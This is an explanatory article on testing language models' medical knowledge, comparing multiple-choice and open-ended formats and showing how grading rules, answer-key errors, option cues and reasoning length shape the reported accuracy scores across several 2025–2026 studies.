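# Open-ended and multiple-choice tests of medical knowledge in language models, and how grading affects their accuracy scores

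## From a medical question to an accuracy score

Researchers test the medical knowledge of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with exam questions like those given to medical students. In the multiple-choice format, the model receives a question with a fixed list of options and must select one. In the open-ended format, it receives only the question and answers in its own words. Both formats usually produce a single accuracy score, the share of answers that count as correct under a stated marking rule.

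Qiao Jin, a physician who researches medical AI, writes in a blog post that multiple-choice tests are cheap to mark because nobody with clinical training has to read the answers. Jin adds that clinicians treating real patients are not given a list of options, and that a model can pick the right option for a bad reason. Open-ended tests, in Jin's view, are closer to clinical practice but much harder to mark.

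### One question in both formats

Take an invented question in the style of a licensing exam:

> A 38-year-old woman has had pain in the front of her neck for two weeks, with palpitations and a tremor. A month ago she had a fever and a sore throat. Her thyroid gland is tender. Blood tests show high free thyroxine, suppressed thyroid-stimulating hormone and a raised erythrocyte sedimentation rate. The gland takes up almost no radioactive iodine. What is the most likely diagnosis?
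>
> A. Graves disease
> B. Subacute thyroiditis
> C. Toxic multinodular goitre
> D. Hashimoto thyroiditis

The answer key, meaning the answer recorded as correct, is B.

In the multiple-choice format, the model receives all of this plus an instruction to return one letter. A program finds the letter in the reply and compares it with the key. B earns a point and anything else earns nothing. The scoring rule must also cover replies that contain no usable letter. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, allowed up to ten retries after a failed reply, then counted any remaining refusals, cut-off replies and unreadable output as wrong. They calculated accuracy by dividing the number of correct answers by all 1,273 questions in their test.

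In the open-ended format, the model receives only the case and the final question. Suppose one model answers "de Quervain thyroiditis", another "thyroiditis" and a third "Graves disease". The third answer is wrong. The first is right because de Quervain thyroiditis is another name for the disease in the key, but a program that searched for the key's exact words would reject it. The second is hard to grade because it names the right family of diseases but not which one the patient has, and option D is also a thyroiditis.

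So a rater or a model grader has to judge each answer. A rater is a person, usually a clinician, and a model grader is a language model that marks another model's answers. *Aloe-Vision* (2026), a paper on medical models that handle images as well as text, had four medical experts label answers correct, partially correct or incorrect, with at least two experts on every question. An answer was correct if it matched the reference answer, even at a different level of detail, and partially correct if it captured only part of the required information. Two careful experts could disagree about whether "thyroiditis" is a correct answer with less detail or only part of the required information.

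The last step before calculating accuracy is deciding how much credit a partially correct answer gets. If 60 out of 100 answers are correct, 20 are partially correct and 20 are incorrect, accuracy is 60% when partially correct answers get no credit, 70% when they get half credit, and 80% when they get full credit.

### The standard question sets

Most of the results in this field come from a handful of public question sets, and four of them recur.

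- **MedQA.** Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, gathered 12,723 English questions from real and mock versions of the US medical licensing exam, many of them long patient descriptions like the one above. The test portion has 1,273 questions with four options each.
- **MedMCQA.** Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022), in *MedMCQA*, collected 193,155 four-option questions from Indian postgraduate medical entrance exams and mock tests. The questions cover 21 subjects and are short, about 13 words on average.
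- **PubMedQA.** Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019), in *PubMedQA*, turned the titles of research papers into questions, which the model answers with yes, no or maybe after reading the abstract without its conclusion. The test portion has 500 questions.
- **MedBullets.** Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*, took 308 clinical cases that an exam-preparation site had posted publicly since April 2022. The set exists in a four-option and a five-option version.

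A researcher can turn MedQA, MedMCQA or MedBullets into an open-ended test by deleting the options and keeping the text of the correct one as the reference answer. This does not work for PubMedQA, because the model would still be choosing among yes, no and maybe.

### Percentage points, and how little a small gap means

In 2020, the best method that Jin, Pan and colleagues tried answered 36.7% of MedQA's English test questions correctly. Nananukul and Kejriwal ran fourteen models on the same test in late September 2026 for their paper *From Small to Large*. The two best, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, both scored 94.7%.

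That rise can be expressed as a difference of 58 percentage points or as a relative increase of 158%, which is the difference divided by the starting value (58 / 36.7). Both are correct, but they are not interchangeable, and papers in this area mix them up, usually by writing "%" for a difference in points. For example, Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4 "drops over 12%" from MedQA to MedBullets. Its accuracies on the four-option versions were 78.6% and 66.2%, so the drop was 12.4 percentage points, or nearly 16% in relative terms. Near the top of the scale, both measures can obscure a large drop in errors. A model that goes from 95% to 97% gains 2 points, or about 2% in relative terms, but makes 40% fewer mistakes.

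The best models score about 95% on MedQA, so small differences between them mean little. In the test that Freyer and colleagues ran in October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol came first with 96.86% and Gemini 3.8 Flash second with 96.78%, both at a low reasoning setting, a gap of one question out of 1,273. Retrying after garbled replies had a much larger effect. It raised the scores of 15 of the 28 model configurations by 0.08 to 5.26 points, with the largest gain taking GLM-5 from 89.71% to 94.97%. Retries can therefore move a model from the middle of the table to near the top, although they have nothing to do with medicine.

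Neither study included the strongest models of December 2026, so the room left on MedQA is probably smaller still.

### Where error enters

Error here means any difference between the reported accuracy and the accuracy a perfect test of the same knowledge would give. It can arise in six places.

The number of answer options is one of the things that affect an accuracy score. Chen and colleagues tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 on four-option and five-option versions of the same MedBullets cases. The five-option version kept the same correct answers and added one wrong option. When simply asked for the answer, every model did worse with five options. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 66.2% to 60.7%.

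Some questions can't be answered as written. Medical students who screened questions for *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) found a MedQA item about a man with stubborn dermatitis that depends on a figure missing from the text-only version. Missing images seem to have little effect on MedQA scores overall. Freyer and colleagues flagged 108 questions that might lack an image, and leaving them out changed no configuration's accuracy by more than 1.1 points.

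The answer key can be wrong. The same students found a question in another set, MedExQA, about which cranial nerve is associated with chewing. The correct answer is the fifth nerve, which was the first option, but the dataset listed a different one. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), US primary care physicians reviewed the whole MedQA test set for wrong keys, missing information and questions with more than one right answer.

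Many doubtful keys, though, are debatable rather than plainly wrong. For PubMedQA, one annotator chose yes, no or maybe after reading the paper's conclusion, and another chose without it. They discussed any disagreements and discarded the questions they could not settle. Jin and colleagues, who built the set, thought the resulting error rate could be as low as 1%. Yet twelve models in the September 2026 study all missed the same 42 of PubMedQA's 500 questions, and a recurring problem was whether a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe". In such cases, the key may be only one of the defensible answers.

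The rating scale and the rater matter only when someone marks free text. The scale is the set of scores a rater can give, and the cut-off is the lowest score that counts as correct. In the example above, changing the cut-off alone raised accuracy from 60% to 80%. Some raters are more severe than others, meaning they tend to give lower marks, and even equally severe raters will disagree about an answer like "thyroiditis". Researchers often report agreement between raters as kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

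Finally, the score depends on the choice of questions. In one study, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 94.7% on MedQA, 89.1% on MedBullets, 83.8% on MedMCQA and 78.0% on PubMedQA, so no single figure is its "medical accuracy". These question sets are also public, so a model's training data may include them. Freyer and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study but did not measure it.

### Random error and bias

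Some of these errors shrink as a test gets longer and some do not. Random error pushes a score up as often as down. A model guesses luckily on one question and unluckily on the next, or a tired rater misreads an answer now and then, and over many answers the slips mostly cancel. For a model with accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent questions, the typical size of the random error from the draw of questions is

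$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model that scores 95% on 1,273 questions, the standard error is 0.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, a range built to contain the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the test, extends about 1.2 points on each side of the score. Nananukul and Kejriwal report an interval of 93.3% to 95.8% for their two best models on MedQA, and the intervals of their top four models overlap. With 100 questions and the same accuracy, the interval would extend more than 4 points on each side. Halving the random error requires four times as many questions.

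Bias in grading shifts the accuracy score in a consistent direction. A rater who accepts "thyroiditis" for "subacute thyroiditis" on the tenth answer will accept it on the ten-thousandth, so grading more answers makes the score more precise but does not remove the error.

What bias does to a comparison depends on whether the models share it. Write the reported accuracy of model A as its true accuracy $p_A$ plus a bias $b_A$ plus a random error $e_A$, and do the same for model B. The reported gap between them is then

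$$(p_A - p_B) + (b_A - b_B) + (e_A - e_B)$$

If the grading bias is the same for both models, the middle term is zero. Suppose A's true accuracy is 80% and B's is 78%. A lenient rater who adds 5 points to each reports 85% and 83%, and A still leads by 2. But if the rater is lenient only towards long, fluent answers, and only B writes them, the reported scores are 80% for A and 83% for B, which wrongly puts B ahead.

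In practice, some biases affect all models about equally, and others affect some models more. Nananukul and Kejriwal had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the answer keys of their hardest questions, and it judged 125 of them wrong, outdated or ambiguous. Dropping those questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and didn't change the ranking, except that one of two tied DeepSeek models moved slightly ahead of the other. No clinician checked the audit, so the count is rough, but the pattern fits a mostly shared bias. When the same study withheld the answer options, MedGemma 27B, a medical model that Google released in May 2025, dropped from fifth to eighth of twelve. If the aim is to measure what a model can produce unaided, the multiple-choice scores overstated MedGemma's ability more than that of the models ranked near it.

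A flaw in a test can affect models unequally even though they all take the same test. If the answer key for a question is wrong, a model that knows the right answer loses a point, while a model that would have missed the question anyway loses nothing and may gain a point if its answer happens to match the key. Wrong keys therefore tend to make strong and weak models look more alike than they are.

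A grading bias that shifts every model's score by the same amount can still mislead. It doesn't change the ranking, so it doesn't matter to someone choosing between two models. But if a rater adds 5 points to every score, a model whose true accuracy on MedQA is 56% will score 61% and appear to reach the 60% pass mark.

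## How far accuracy changes when the answer options are removed

Language models usually score lower on the same medical questions when the answer options are removed. Reported drops range from about 10 to 40 percentage points, depending largely on which questions researchers chose and how they prompted the models. Removing the options has less effect on which model scores highest.

### Twelve models with and without options

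Nananukul and Kejriwal found the widest gap. In late September 2026, they gave twelve models the same 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets twice, once with four options and once with none. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 graded each free-text answer against the text of the correct option. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without them, a drop of 31.3 percentage points when calculated from unrounded figures (95% interval 30.1 to 32.6).

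Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The token columns in the table below show each model's published total divided by the number of questions. The multiple-choice totals also include PubMedQA.

| Model | Accuracy with options (%) | Accuracy without (%) | Drop (points) | Tokens per question with options | Tokens per question without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8 | 65.9 | 23.9 | 1,620 | 490 |
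| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6 | 60.7 | 28.9 | 2,620 | 1,950 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.9 | 60.0 | 28.9 | 1,890 | 990 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6 | 58.9 | 29.7 | 1,950 | 1,270 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1 | 48.5 | 37.6 | 1,620 | 180 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9 | 57.1 | 27.8 | 1,680 | 400 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.5 | 53.4 | 31.2 | 1,820 | 570 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3 | 46.5 | 36.8 | 5,730 | 530 |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8 | 38.8 | 40.0 | 1,810 | 210 |
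| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.4 | 49.9 | 27.4 | 1,890 | 900 |
| Ministral 8B | 72.6 | 41.2 | 31.3 | 1,870 | 420 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 30.1 | 32.6 | 1,690 | 390 |

The mean drop was about 29 points on MedQA, 28 on MedBullets and 36 on MedMCQA. One likely reason for the larger drop on MedMCQA is that some of its questions depend on the options, such as "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is". Without the four options, any true statement about the tooth would answer the question, but a grader whose answer key has one particular statement will reject nearly all of them.

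Another question in the test asks which of the following is a tool used in gene editing, and the keyed answer is CRISPR. GPT-OSS 20B answered "CRISPR-Cas9" and was marked correct. A model that named zinc-finger nucleases, which are also gene-editing tools, would probably have been marked wrong. Nananukul and Kejriwal left PubMedQA out of this comparison but kept every question from the other three sets, so questions like these account for an unknown share of their 31-point difference.

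### Whether the grader or the answer key explains the drop

A grader that rejects correct answers would also produce a drop in accuracy. To check this, Nananukul and Kejriwal hired a licensed veterinarian to review 50 of the grader's verdicts, 25 acceptances and 25 rejections. The veterinarian agreed with 49 and called the other borderline. In that case, the grader had accepted an answer that named DNA damage in general, while the answer key specified breaks in double-stranded DNA.

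The check is small, and the reviewer was a veterinarian, not a physician. The reviewer also saw each verdict and the grader's reason before judging it, which makes agreement more likely. Still, the check limits how much of the drop wrongful rejections could explain. The grader rejected about 49% of all answers, so roughly 64% of those rejections would have to be mistakes to explain the whole 31-point drop. The veterinarian found no mistakes in 25 rejections. The upper end of a 95% interval for that result is about 13%, which would account for 6 or 7 of the points.

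Errors in the answer key explain even less of the change in accuracy, because a wrong key lowers scores in both formats. Claude Opus 5.5's audit of the keys, described in the previous section, covered 612 questions: the 107 that all twelve models missed, the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and 60 that every model solved, included as a check. A second reviewer had instructions to defend the published key, and a flag stood only if that reviewer also rejected it. Of the 125 flags that stood, 22 were for wrong keys, 3 for outdated keys, and 63 for ambiguous or flawed questions. In the remaining 37, the key was right but another answer was equally defensible.

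Those 37 matter more for open-ended tests than you would expect from their number, because the auditor worked from the printed options, and a question can have defensible answers that its author didn't list.

### Rebuilding the question from its options

Another possible explanation is that the options help models recall answers to these public questions, which they may have seen during training. To test this, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the options and asked it to write the missing question. The grader then decided whether the new question tested the same thing as the original. Success rates ranged from 9.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 26.8% for Qwen 3.7 Plus.

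Models were more accurate on questions they could rebuild, both with the answer options (a mean of 88.4%, compared with 81.0% on the rest) and without them (62.9%, compared with 48.4%). Removing the options therefore lowered mean accuracy by about 26 points on the questions a model could rebuild and 33 points on the others. If recall prompted by the options explained the drop, it should have been larger on the questions a model could rebuild.

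It is also doubtful that rebuilding a question shows memorisation. Two independent runs of Claude Opus 5.5 checked 120 of the accepted reconstructions. Both runs found that a model could have inferred 107 of them from the options and ordinary textbook associations, and neither found a distinctive detail of the original in any of the 120. The researchers also gave models the first half of each of 180 questions and asked for the second half, and naming the dataset did not help the models reproduce the wording. The models may still have seen the questions in training, but these results give little reason to think that memorised text explains the gap between formats.

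### Whether the models reasoned less without options

Nananukul and Kejriwal write that they kept the questions, models and decoding settings the same in both formats and removed only the answer options. But MedGemma 27B used about 1,620 tokens per question with options and 180 without, which suggests that something else changed too. If it worked through the cases step by step in one format and answered immediately in the other, the options are not the only reason its two scores differ.

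The token counts include both the prompt and the reply. According to a note on the study's cost chart, the chart restates the open-ended costs "on an equal-prompt basis", which implies that the prompts for the two formats differed in length. Some of the fall in tokens therefore comes from a shorter prompt.

Providers normally charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads, so the costs help show how the tokens were divided between prompt and reply. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the average cost of a million tokens rose from $1.79 with options to $3.02 without. Input tokens must therefore have made up a larger share of its multiple-choice total, so a longer prompt explains much of the difference between the two totals. For MedGemma 27B, the average cost fell from $4.03 with options to $3.35 without, so its replies must have shrunk at least as steeply as its total, which fell ninefold.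 The questions average 82 words, or more than 100 tokens, so its total of 180 tokens without options leaves fewer than 80 for the instructions and the reply together, enough for a few sentences at most.

The three models whose token use fell most also had the largest drops in accuracy. Token use fell by a factor of nearly eleven for Qwen 3.5 9B and about nine for the two MedGemma models, but by no more than a factor of five for any other model. Qwen 3.5 9B and the MedGemma models lost between 36.8 and 40.0 points of accuracy, while the other nine models lost 29 points on average. In the multiple-choice test, Qwen 3.5 9B used its reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. A supplementary comparison implies that turning this mode off in that test would have lowered its accuracy by about 2.9 points.

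Shorter reasoning can't explain the whole drop. Qwen 3.7 Plus used three quarters as many tokens without options as with them and still lost 28.9 points, and DeepSeek V4 Flash used two thirds as many and lost 29.7. But shorter reasoning may partly explain why the two MedGemma models lost the most, since they also used the fewest tokens without options. That weakens the authors' suggestion that medically trained models rely more on the options. So does the result on MedBullets alone, where MedGemma 4B lost 28.4 points, which is the average for all twelve models.

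### A test with the opposite imbalance

Another comparison instead gave models more room to reason when the options were removed. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,035 diagnostic cases, with the findings of each case spread over several turns of a conversation. The multiple-choice prompt required a structured answer with no explanation, while the open-ended prompt allowed the model to explain its reasoning briefly. Mean accuracy still fell from 76.9% with options to 57.0% without them.

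Three of the seven models were general-purpose (GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B) and four had medical training (MedGemma-27B, MedGemma-1.5-4B, Med42-70B and Med42-8B). The two MedGemma models lost the least accuracy when the answer options were removed. With each question set weighted by its number of cases, MedGemma-1.5-4B lost about 12 points and MedGemma-27B about 15, while GPT-OSS-20B lost 28. The medical models lost 17 points on average and the general-purpose models 23, the opposite of what Nananukul and Kejriwal found.

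Two of the models appear in both studies, which allows a more direct comparison of the drops in percentage points.

| Model and question set | Drop in Nananukul and Kejriwal | Drop in Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B, MedQA | 35.9 | 11.1 |
| MedGemma 27B, MedBullets | 32.3 | 19.3 |
| MedGemma 27B, MedMCQA | 41.4 | 13.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, MedQA | 23.3 | 27.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, MedBullets | 22.1 | 21.0 |
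| GPT-OSS 20B, MedMCQA | 34.3 | 23.1 |

On MedQA, GPT-OSS 20B scored about 85% with options in both studies and lost a similar amount in each without them. MedGemma 27B scored 92.0% with options when it could explain its answers and 75.3% when it couldn't. Without options, it scored 56.1% in the test where its replies were very short and 64.2% in the test that invited some reasoning. The studies used different samples, prompts and graders, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reply length. Still, a large part of MedGemma's 36-point drop on MedQA seems to have come from its shorter replies.

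The MedMCQA rows suggest a different cause, which is that some questions, such as "which statement is true?", don't make sense without options. Fang and colleagues used only 174 MedMCQA questions, all asking for a diagnosis. These still make sense without options, and both models lost much less accuracy on them than on the full mix of questions.

The marking in *ROUNDS* was lenient. When a text-matching rule could not settle an answer, GPT-5-mini was given the options, but not the key, and chose the one that meant the same as the model's answer. Text matching alone would have put mean open-ended accuracy at 35.0%, so the grader added 22 points, more than the whole difference between the formats. Two resident physicians reviewed 70 of the answers GPT-5-mini handled and confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it had accepted. Most of the others were related diagnoses, such as an associated condition.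 If that rate held for all the answers counted as correct because of the grader, open-ended accuracy would be nearer 50% and the drop nearer 27 points. This estimate is rough, but it shows how much the size of a format effect depends on the grader.

### Earlier and later results from simulated consultations

Fang and colleagues describe their result as an extension of CRAFT-MD, a framework that Shreya Johri and colleagues published in 2025 for testing models in simulated conversations with patients. Johri's team had already found that models diagnosed less accurately in free response than when choosing among four options. *ROUNDS* reuses two sets of skin cases from CRAFT-MD, one taken from public teaching material and one that dermatologists wrote. On the public set, removing the options lowered mean accuracy from 79.7% to 44.3%, the largest drop of any set in the study. On the dermatologists'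 set, GPT-5-mini answered every case correctly with options and 84.8% of them without.

*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,387 cases from MedQA, MedMCQA and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The researchers used an automatic filter and two general practitioners to select only written cases where the task is to give a diagnosis. Where the source supplied options, they compared three versions of each case: the original with options, the original without them, and a standardised record that sorts the same facts under fixed headings. Removing the options lowered accuracy by 10 to 26 points, depending on the model. Rewriting the case as a record lowered it by a few more points.

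The same paper reports a larger drop, of 13 to 39 points, when a model has to question a simulated patient instead of reading the whole record. Neither test has answer options, so this drop does not measure the effect of removing them. GPT-4o, for example, diagnosed 67.5% of cases correctly from the record and 31.6% through conversation. Most of that loss probably comes from information the model never collected, since its questions drew out only about 10% of the facts in the record.

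Working from the record without any answer options, the fifteen models tested by Mohamed and colleagues diagnosed between 33% and 72% of cases correctly. Adding the options raised accuracy by 10 to 26 percentage points. That gain is large, but it is smaller than the accuracy the models reached without options, so it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that most of a model's multiple-choice accuracy comes from exploiting them.

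### The level of the score and the ranking of models

If removing the answer options lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and the multiple-choice and open-ended scores still correlate perfectly. A grading bias shared by all models has the same effect.

The strongest evidence in favour of multiple-choice tests comes from *EHRNote-ChatQA* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), a set of five-option questions about the discharge summaries of real hospital patients. The questions are grouped into conversations, each with several linked questions. The researchers picked 200 conversations at random, containing 3,286 questions, and had 23 models answer them again in free text, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. Half of the questions ask about the patient, and half ask which part of the notes supports the previous answer.

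For the questions about the patient, the Pearson correlation between multiple-choice and open-ended accuracy, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, was 0.948. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the models, was 0.879. The correlations for the questions about supporting evidence were similar, at 0.934 and 0.890. Kim and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice testing is a practical choice for their benchmark, which seems right for comparing models in broad terms. But a correlation does not measure how far the scores fell, so these figures do not conflict with the large drops in the other studies.

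The scores for the two formats in Nananukul and Kejriwal have a Pearson correlation of 0.90 and a Spearman correlation of 0.91 (calculated from the table above), even though the mean score fell by 31 points. For the seven models in *ROUNDS*, the Spearman correlation is 0.82.

Two features of *EHRNote-ChatQA* also make a high correlation easier to get. First, the 23 models scored from 43% to 98% on the full set of multiple-choice questions about patients, and almost any sensible test would rank models that far apart in roughly the same order. Second, the answers are in the notes the model is given. The questions also require clinical knowledge, but they test recall less than a licensing exam does, so the result may not carry over to exam questions about medical facts.

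High correlations can also hide changes among models with similar scores, which are often the ones readers want to compare. GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus tied on MedQA with options but scored 76.5% and 70.2% without them. Over all 2,576 questions, the top four models were within 1.2 points of each other with options and within 7 points without them, so the open-ended test showed differences between models that the multiple-choice test could not.

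Lower in the table, MedGemma 27B fell three places, as mentioned above, and GPT-OSS 20B rose from tenth to seventh. In *ROUNDS*, the same two models moved in the opposite directions, with MedGemma-27B rising from fourth to second and GPT-OSS-20B falling from second to fourth. These opposite results suggest that much of the change in rank depends on the prompt and the choice of questions, so neither study's result alone is good evidence about the effect of medical training.

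The evidence is just as mixed on whether answer options raise small models' scores more than large models'. Nananukul and Kejriwal paired a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers. The larger model led by an average of 10.1 points with options and 13.4 without, and the gap widened in all six pairs. With only six pairs, the widening is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level after a strict correction for the number of tests they ran.

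How the gap between larger and smaller models changes also depends on the scale used to measure it. The odds of a correct answer are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. At the average scores, the larger models' odds were about 2.0 times those of the smaller models with answer options and 1.7 times without them, so the gap narrowed by this measure. Near the top of the percentage scale, scores have less room to rise, so the same difference in ability appears as fewer points.

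In *ROUNDS*, the gap between larger and smaller models narrowed even in percentage points when the answer options were removed. MedGemma-27B led MedGemma-1.5-4B by about 21 points with options and 18 without, and Med42-70B led Med42-8B by about 12 points with options and 9 without. Two pairs are too few to show how removing options generally affects the gap, but they are enough to reject a general rule that multiple-choice scores make small models look better than they are.

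None of the four groups tested the strongest models of December 2026. The best performer in the September test, GPT-5.6 Luna, dates from July 2026 and had the smallest drop of the twelve models, 23.9 points. The gap may shrink as models improve, but the evidence for this comes largely from that one model, since the three models with the next-highest accuracy when given options each lost about 29 points, close to the average.

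## Why answer options raise the score

Twelve models lost 31 points on average when Nananukul and Kejriwal took away the answer options. Part of that is guessing, and its size is easy to calculate. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and picks at random among $m$ options on the rest. Its expected multiple-choice score is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{m}$$

If $k$ is the open-ended average of 50.9% and there are four options, this gives 63.2%. The models averaged 82.3% with options. Guessing therefore explains about 12 points of the 31-point increase, and something else must explain the other 19.

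Weak models gain more from guessing because they have to guess on more questions. Without options, the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, lost 32.6 points and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 23.9. By the formula, guessing accounts for 17.5 of those points for Llama and 8.5 for Luna, so both models lost about 15 points for reasons other than guessing.

The same subtraction leaves 15 to 20 points for nine of the twelve models, and 23 to 25 points for the two MedGemma models and Qwen 3.5 9B. Those three also had the largest drops in token use when the options were removed, so shorter reasoning is a likely reason for their larger remainders.

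### Elimination, recognition and cues

The formula treats every question as either known or a blind guess, but a model can have partial knowledge. In the invented thyroid case from the first section, the gland takes up almost no radioactive iodine. That makes Graves disease and toxic multinodular goitre very unlikely, since both usually come with normal or high uptake. A model with only this knowledge can rule out two options by elimination and has an even chance of guessing correctly between the other two.

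Answer options can raise the score through recognition and through cues in the wording. A model might not produce the name "subacute thyroiditis" unprompted, but might connect it with a recent fever and a tender gland when the name is listed. Cues point to the right answer without requiring medical knowledge, for example when one option is precise and the other three are vague.

The twelve models picked the correct option on about 64% of the questions they had missed in free text, assuming they also got right with options every question they had got right without them. Blind guessing would succeed on 25% of the missed questions, and even a model that could always narrow the options to two before guessing would get only 50%.

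Answer options can also help a model notice that its first answer is wrong, because that answer may not be among them. The grader rejected roughly 15,000 free-text answers, and only 482 of them repeated a wrong option word for word. Others may have named an option in different words, since only about a quarter of the accepted answers repeated the correct option word for word. If wrong answers that named an option matched its wording at the same rate, about one in eight rejected answers named a listed option. In most of the other cases, a model that saw the options would have to reconsider. This estimate is very rough, and some of the rejected answers were probably vague, or defensible but absent from the answer key.

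A model that scores higher with answer options may still be using medical knowledge. A doctor would also rule out Graves disease because of low iodine uptake. The multiple-choice score overstates what a model can produce unaided, but part of the excess is partial knowledge that the open-ended score doesn't credit. Only the cues in the options are unrelated to medicine, and researchers can test for them by showing a model the options without the question.

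### Scores with the question hidden

*It is Too Many Options* (Singh, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) introduces FreeMedQA, a set of medical questions that each have a free-response and a multiple-choice version. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B were on average 39.43 percentage points less accurate in free response. Human accuracy fell by 22.29, presumably also in percentage points, since the paper compares the two figures directly.

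People also guess and eliminate options, and their scores fall more than half as much as the models' when the options are removed. A large drop is therefore not by itself a sign that a model has no medical understanding. Not all of the remaining 17-point difference reflects a weakness specific to models, because a group that knows fewer of the answers has more to gain from guessing. Comparing the two drops fairly would require both groups' starting scores.

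The researchers then hid more and more of the question text but left the options in place. With the whole question hidden, the models still scored 6.70 points above chance on average, and GPT-4o reached 37.34%. Free-response accuracy was close to zero, as expected.

The answer options alone carry some information. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of this from outside medicine. Balepur and colleagues (2024) found that models shown only the options beat a simple baseline in 11 of 12 comparisons, by as much as 33 points. Memorised questions did not fully explain this result. The models also compared the options with one another and could sometimes infer the question. Nananukul and Kejriwal's question-rebuilding test relies on this ability to infer the question from the options.

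But 6.70 points above chance is a small effect, and it matters only on questions where the model would otherwise guess. If the models in the September 2026 test gained 6.70 points on the 49% of questions they missed in free text, their average would rise by about 3 points.

### Questions about an organ that does not exist

Another way to rule out prior knowledge is to ask about something fictional. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) invented an organ called the Glianorex for *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*. A physician wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded it into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then wrote four-option questions from their textbook, 488 in total. The researchers also had the questions translated into French.

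The models tested had never seen the textbooks, but they averaged 63.8% across the two languages. They ranged from GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Two physicians who tried 100 of the English questions scored 27% each, about what random guessing would produce.

If these results carried over to real exams, they would explain the whole gap between formats. A model that gets 64% on multiple-choice questions it knows nothing about could, without any medical knowledge, match the twelve models' multiple-choice scores on the questions they missed in free text. Whether the results carry over depends on how the models found the answers.

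Griot and colleagues examined this with DeepSeek-V3-0324, a model from March 2025. It scored 70.1% on the full questions and 46.5% from the options alone. In its written reasoning, it sometimes applied general medical principles to the fictional diseases and sometimes invented facts about them. It also used exam technique, reasoning in one case that highly specific answers are often right when the others are generic. The options it chose didn't differ significantly in length from the alternatives, so it did not simply pick the longest one.

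The obvious objection is that language models wrote the questions. A model takes the right answer from a textbook passage but has to make up three wrong ones, which may be blander or less consistent with the question. Other work suggests that this happens. *MCQG-SRefine* (2024), a paper on generating exam questions, describes a model-written question whose case description gave away the answer until a revision fixed it and also put the wrong options into a consistent format. *Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine* describes mixed evidence on difficulty. Some studies raise the concern that model-written questions are easier than those by educators, while others find them comparable.

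To limit bias, Griot and colleagues used two different models to write the questions, balanced the position of the right answer and had physicians check samples. Their argument that leftover bias is unlikely to explain the gap is weak. It rests partly on the physicians' low scores, which show that two people did not find the cues, but a language model may notice regularities in model-written text that people miss. Using two models to write the questions helps only if their writing doesn't share the same patterns.

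The options-only scores also fit the objection. DeepSeek-V3 scored 46.5% on Glianorex, well above GPT-4o's 37.34% on FreeMedQA, although part of that difference may come from the models. The Glianorex test shows that a model can get a high multiple-choice score without any knowledge of the subject, but it doesn't measure how much of a MedQA score is obtained that way.

### Replacing the right answer

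In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 real exam questions from MedQA and replaced only the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. In March and April 2025, the team gave both versions of those 68 questions to six models, with instructions to reason step by step.

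All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.65% to 83.82%, o3-mini from 95.59% to 79.41% and Llama-3.3-70B from 80.88% to 42.65%. The paper calls the drops relative, but its figures, from 8.82 to 38.24, are percentage points. Llama's relative loss was 47%. The drops are imprecise because there were only 68 questions. The 95% interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop is 2.7 to 18.9 points.

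The two versions are not equally hard, so even a model that truly reasons could score lower on one of them. Bedi and colleagues take a fall in score to point to pattern matching because the medicine is the same in both. But a test-taker can choose a listed diagnosis by finding one that fits, whereas choosing "none of the other answers" requires confidence that every listed diagnosis is wrong. Many MedQA questions also ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, and one of the remaining options will always be the best of those left.

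Students also find the change hard. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an educational study by DiBattista and colleagues in which the average score fell from 0.614 to 0.418 when "none of the above" was the right answer. This drop of nearly 20 points is larger than that of DeepSeek-R1 or o3-mini, although the questions were different.

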